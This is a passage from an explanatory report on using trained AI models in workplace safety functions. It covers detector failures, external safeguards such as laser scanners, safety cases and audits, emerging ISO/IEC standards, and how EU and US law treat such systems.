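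The correct response to the same camera image can also change. Suppose a model learned that a robot arm may keep moving when a person is 0.8 metres away, because the arm stops in half a second. The company then speeds up the arm, which now takes three-quarters of a second to stop. At a walking speed of 1.6 metres a second, the safe distance has grown to 1.2 metres, but the model will still let the arm move when a person is 0.9 metres away. Steimers and Schneider call this concept drift. A conventional controller would also need a new setting, but an engineer could look up the documented distance and change it.

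One recommended safety measure is to choose simple models where possible, so that people can remove features that have no causal connection with the result. The others are safety margins, safe failure and safeguards outside the model.

Engineers who know roughly where a beam will break load it well below that point. The equivalent for a classifier is to trust only cases far from the boundary between "person" and "no person". This works poorly where training data are sparse, as with the worker in the silver heat-resistant suit. Suppose everything in the training pictures had a brightness of about 0.3, the people were 1.7 metres tall and the boxes 0.4 metres. Two detectors give a positive score to anything they classify as a person:

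detector 1 = height − 1

detector 2 = height − 1 − 3 × (brightness − 0.3)

Both detectors classify every training picture correctly, with scores of 0.7 for people and −0.6 for boxes. The worker in the suit is 1.7 metres tall and has a brightness of 0.9. Detector 1 gives him a score of 0.7, but detector 2 gives him −1.1, which is farther from the boundary than the score of any box. That score seems to show with high confidence that he isn't a person, although the training data gave no reason to prefer either formula. An engineer who ran both detectors could stop the arm when they disagreed. But similar models often make the same mistake, so agreement wouldn't prove that the area was empty.

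To make a system fail safely, the designer must also know which state is safe. A robot arm should stop when its controller is uncertain, but a fan that clears toxic gas should keep running, and a crane with a load in the air may have no completely safe option.

### Letting a simple device limit the trained one

External protection is the most promising of these measures for machines because it doesn't require proof that the trained model is nearly perfect. Steimers and Schneider describe supervision functions that take over when they detect a danger.

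Suppose a robot arm packs boxes near people. A trained camera model chooses the next box and slows the arm when it predicts that somebody will approach. A laser scanner measures the distance to the nearest object, and a conventional controller stops the arm if anything comes too close. The camera model can't override this stop.

If the model's mistakes create a dangerous situation once in 100 hours, and the scanner and controller fail to stop the arm in one such situation in 10,000, the arm endangers somebody once in a million hours. The company can show that the model is good enough by testing it for about 300 hours, or less than two weeks, without a dangerous situation. If the company relied on the model alone, the testing would take 342 years. The calculation assumes that the model fails independently of the scanner and controller, and that the scanner can detect the person. A scanner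 that sweeps the floor at ankle height might miss somebody leaning in over a table.

The same parts can also form a much riskier design. To avoid needless stops, a company might let the camera model override a light curtain when a stray pallet triggers it. If the model mistakes a person for a pallet, it switches off the protection. The model would therefore have to meet the full target by itself, and the 3 million hours would apply again. A buyer should find out whether the trained part can only add a stop or can also cancel one.

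BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*, a notice from the British standards body about planned international guidance, covers both AI used within a safety function and conventional safety functions that protect people from an AI system. But a conventional safety function such as a laser scanner can't protect a press operator from an unfair risk score. For decisions about people, the nearest equivalent is a fixed rule, such as one against relaxing precautions when injury rates are low.

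### Risks that researchers leave out

Many developers of safety tools don't discuss such problems in their publications. Huber and colleagues examined 20 research systems, published since 2022, that monitor or assist industrial workers, including smart helmets, fall detectors and cameras that check protective equipment. They checked each paper against 11 objectives in ISO/IEC 23894, an international standard on managing AI risk.

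Nearly every paper discussed the availability and quality of training data. None discussed fairness or environmental impact, and many omitted safety, security, privacy, maintenance and the expertise needed to run the system. Most papers on networks of wearable and other sensors addressed privacy, but most papers on cameras did not. One exception used a camera to detect workers climbing too high without identifying them.

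The attention to data is encouraging, but a developer can collect plenty of varied pictures and still have no plan for checking the system a year later. One paper on a camera helmet said the helmet's performance would need regular monitoring but didn't propose how to do it. Practical trials can reveal problems that no data set would. In one trial, workers found the device on a smart helmet too heavy and attached it to other parts of their bodies, where it reported falls that hadn't happened.

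The omissions may be less serious than they look, because these were mostly prototypes and a team may have considered a risk without writing about it. Huber and colleagues also used their own judgement about which risks mattered for each system. Their approach to physical safety, however, may be too lenient. They looked for systems that could injure somebody directly, such as drones, and concluded that most of the 20 could not. But a proximity alarm that fails silently can also lead to an injury if workers have stopped checking around them.

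### Safety cases, audits and certificates

In 2024, Howard and Schulte proposed safety cases, independent audit and certification as ways to keep workplace AI safe. A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a given system is safe enough for a specific use and place. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988. The operator has to make the argument, and a regulator can challenge it.

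Part of the safety argument for a trained detector on a press, with a light curtain as a second line of protection, might look like this.

| Claim | Evidence | What could make it false |
|---|---|---|
| The tests resemble the work at this press | Several weeks of notes on gloves, lighting and postures | A new glove supplier |
| The detector misses very few hands | Results of varied test reaches, with every miss listed | Thousands of nearly identical reaches |
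| The curtain stops the press if the detector fails | Calculated failure rate and regular tests | A power supply that both devices share |
| The company will notice important changes | A named person with dates for checks | A person with no time to do them |

Setting out the argument this way makes gaps easier to find, and people who work at the press can question the first claim without understanding the network. But the writer usually wants to conclude that the system is safe. After a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board, an official review found that its safety case was full of errors and that the people preparing it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. Steimers and Schneider also criticise earlier proposals for AI safety cases for lacking a detailed list of criteria, and offer their eight sources of risk as such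 a list.

An independent audit can counter some of this optimism if the auditor can examine the training data, the test failures and the workplace. For an injury model, the auditor would also need a source outside the company's log, such as a confidential survey of workers. Who chooses and pays the auditor also matters, because a vendor can avoid auditors known to be strict.

With certification, an independent body confirms that a product meets a published standard. This helps a small workshop that can't examine a neural network itself. But a certificate applies to a particular version and stated use, so it can't show that the workshop's lighting matches the lighting in the tests. Certifiers also need a standard with requirements specific enough to check.

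### Standards still being written

That standard does not yet exist for most trained safety functions. According to the 2024 technical report, mature functional safety standards did not cover AI, and some explicitly forbade it. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508, which the report draws on, lists AI in its table of software design techniques only as a way to correct faults, and marks it "not recommended" at levels 2 to 4.

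The technical report sorts AI technologies by how far existing standards can apply to them, and their uses by how much they affect the final system. Where existing standards don't fit, it proposes identifying the properties a system needs and setting acceptance criteria for each stage of building and running the model. It is guidance, so a manufacturer can't be certified as compliant with it.

Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will be a technical specification, which can contain requirements but ranks below a full international standard. It will have three parts, covering requirements, guidance and examples. ISO/IEC registered the project for the first part in May 2024. The part containing the examples was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to the ISO/IEC project record. Until the specification is published, a manufacturer who wants to use a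 trained model in a safety function has to persuade an assessor case by case, and two assessors may reasonably disagree.

### What the law requires

Laws can require sound data, a reason for the person affected, or only a safe result.

| Law | Sound data | A reason for the person affected | A safe result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for managing workers | Yes | Yes | Partly, through rules on risk and accuracy |
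| EU data protection law | Yes, for data about individuals | Yes, for some automated decisions | No |
| EU Machinery Regulation | To be added by August 2028 | No | Yes |
| EU Platform Work Directive | Mostly limits what platforms may collect | Yes | Yes, for employed platform workers |
| US Occupational Safety and Health Act | No | No | Yes |

The AI Act of 2024 comes closest to addressing all the complaints about data, context and opacity. Its main duties apply to "high-risk" systems, including some employment systems listed in Annex III, such as those that allocate tasks according to people's behaviour or characteristics, or that monitor and evaluate them. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) notes that not every AI system in a listed area is high-risk. A system that takes an operator off a press because of a score would probably qualify, but a camera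 that only beeps when someone isn't wearing a helmet might not. Software that ranks companies for inspection isn't among the listed employment uses.

Article 10 requires the developer of a high-risk system to use data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the system's purpose. The data must also reflect the setting in which people will use the system. Developers have to state what they assume their data measure, so the developer who compared sites A and B would have to write that each log entry represents an injury. An auditor could then ask how many injuries go unrecorded. The Act doesn't require a particular method for estimating that number, so an auditor might still accept a poor estimate.

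Other articles require instructions that let employers interpret the output, and a design that lets people override the system and takes automation bias into account. Employers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and authority, and tell workers before using such a system. Meeting these requirements does not prove that the oversight works. When a decision seriously affects a person, Article 86 entitles them to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The press operator could use this right to learn that her file lists her as new.

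However, she will have to wait. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the main duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The date for AI in regulated products is now 2 August 2028. The regulation attributes the delay to the late arrival of standards and national authorities. The right to an explanation was not postponed, but it depends on the definition of a high-risk system, which was, so in practice she probably can't use it before December 2027 either.

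Some systems may remain exempt for longer. If a vendor lawfully sells one unit of a system before the deadline, it can keep selling identical units afterwards without meeting the new requirements, until it significantly changes the design. A company that buys a worker-scoring program in 2029 should therefore ask when the first copy went on sale.

Data protection law already gives the operator some help. Steimers and Schneider cite its principle that personal data must be accurate, which lets her have the entry "new to the task" corrected. They also cite the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, though this right has exceptions. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a score can itself be such a decision if somebody else relies heavily on it. In 2025, it ruled that a woman refused a phone contract after an automated credit check was entitled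 to an intelligible explanation of how her data had been used, and that a complex formula alone would not be enough. A vendor therefore can't meet the duty to explain by giving the operator its 500 decision trees.

### Machines that learn

Under the Omnibus, the AI Act's main requirements no longer apply directly to machinery. Instead, the European Commission must write corresponding requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, from a French body that studies workplace accident insurance and prevention in Europe, explains that a manufacturer should not in principle need a separate assessment under each law. The new requirements must reflect the part of the AI Act that includes data quality, transparency and human oversight.

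The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, according to IBF Solutions, a company that advises manufacturers. The regulation's 2023 text requires an independent body to assess safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". The control system must not make a machine act outside its defined task and space, which in practice favours designs like the laser scanner that limits a trained model. The control system must also allow people to correct the machine at any time and keep records of safety-related decisions for a year. Those records would help an investigator, but the requirement to keep them doesn't give an injured worker a right to an explanation.

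It is unclear whether "self-evolving" covers a model that stops learning before it leaves the factory. Manufacturers have a financial reason to prefer a reading that excludes such models, since it could spare them the independent assessment. Excluding them would make little sense for safety, because a fixed network can miss a kneeling worker as easily as one that keeps learning.

The Omnibus also changed the AI Act's definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure endangers people or property. The European Union lets the provider determine the purpose, and excludes functions solely for convenience or efficiency. A vendor might therefore market a people-detecting camera as a way to reduce stoppages, but the second part of the definition should still apply if the camera's failure could hurt workers.

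### Platform workers, and an American contrast

The Platform Work Directive covers people who get work through digital platforms, such as couriers and drivers. Ius Laboris' *EU Platform Work Directive* lists transparency, human oversight, safety and accountability in algorithmic management among the directive's aims. The directive entitles workers to an explanation of significant automated decisions and to a review by a person. It bans platforms from processing certain data, including data about workers' emotional state. Platforms must also assess whether their software increases the risk of accidents, stress or strain for workers with an employment relationship, and must not use it in ways that put undue pressure on them.

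A courier whose app sets delivery times that require speeding would therefore have grounds to complain about both the lack of a reason and the danger. Member states have until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and Parekh and Bell's *EU Platform Work Directive* describes uncertainty about how they will do so. A warehouse worker whose employer uses similar software isn't covered unless she works through a platform.

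American federal law is much less specific about software. Under the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, employers must keep workplaces free from recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. This duty is the same whether a relay or a neural network stops a press, and the Act contains no general right to an explanation. Employers can therefore adopt a better device without waiting for new rules. But it may be hard to establish that a hazard was "recognised" if nobody in the industry had seen the failure before.

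OSHA's older rules for some machines go further. If a mechanical power press has a presence-sensing device such as a light curtain, the minimum distance from the sensing field to the point of operation is the press's stopping time multiplied by 63 inches a second, the same 1.6 metres a second used in the light-curtain example. If the device has a fault, the press must still be able to stop normally, and it must not make another stroke until somebody corrects the fault. Inspectors have no comparable formula for assessing the pictures in a training set.

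Some states require employers to give reasons as well. Since 2022, California has required large warehouse employers to tell workers their quotas in writing, and workers who believe a quota is unsafe can request their own work-speed data. A picker can use this information to show that her quota leaves no time to lift safely, but not to find out why an injury model gave her a high score.
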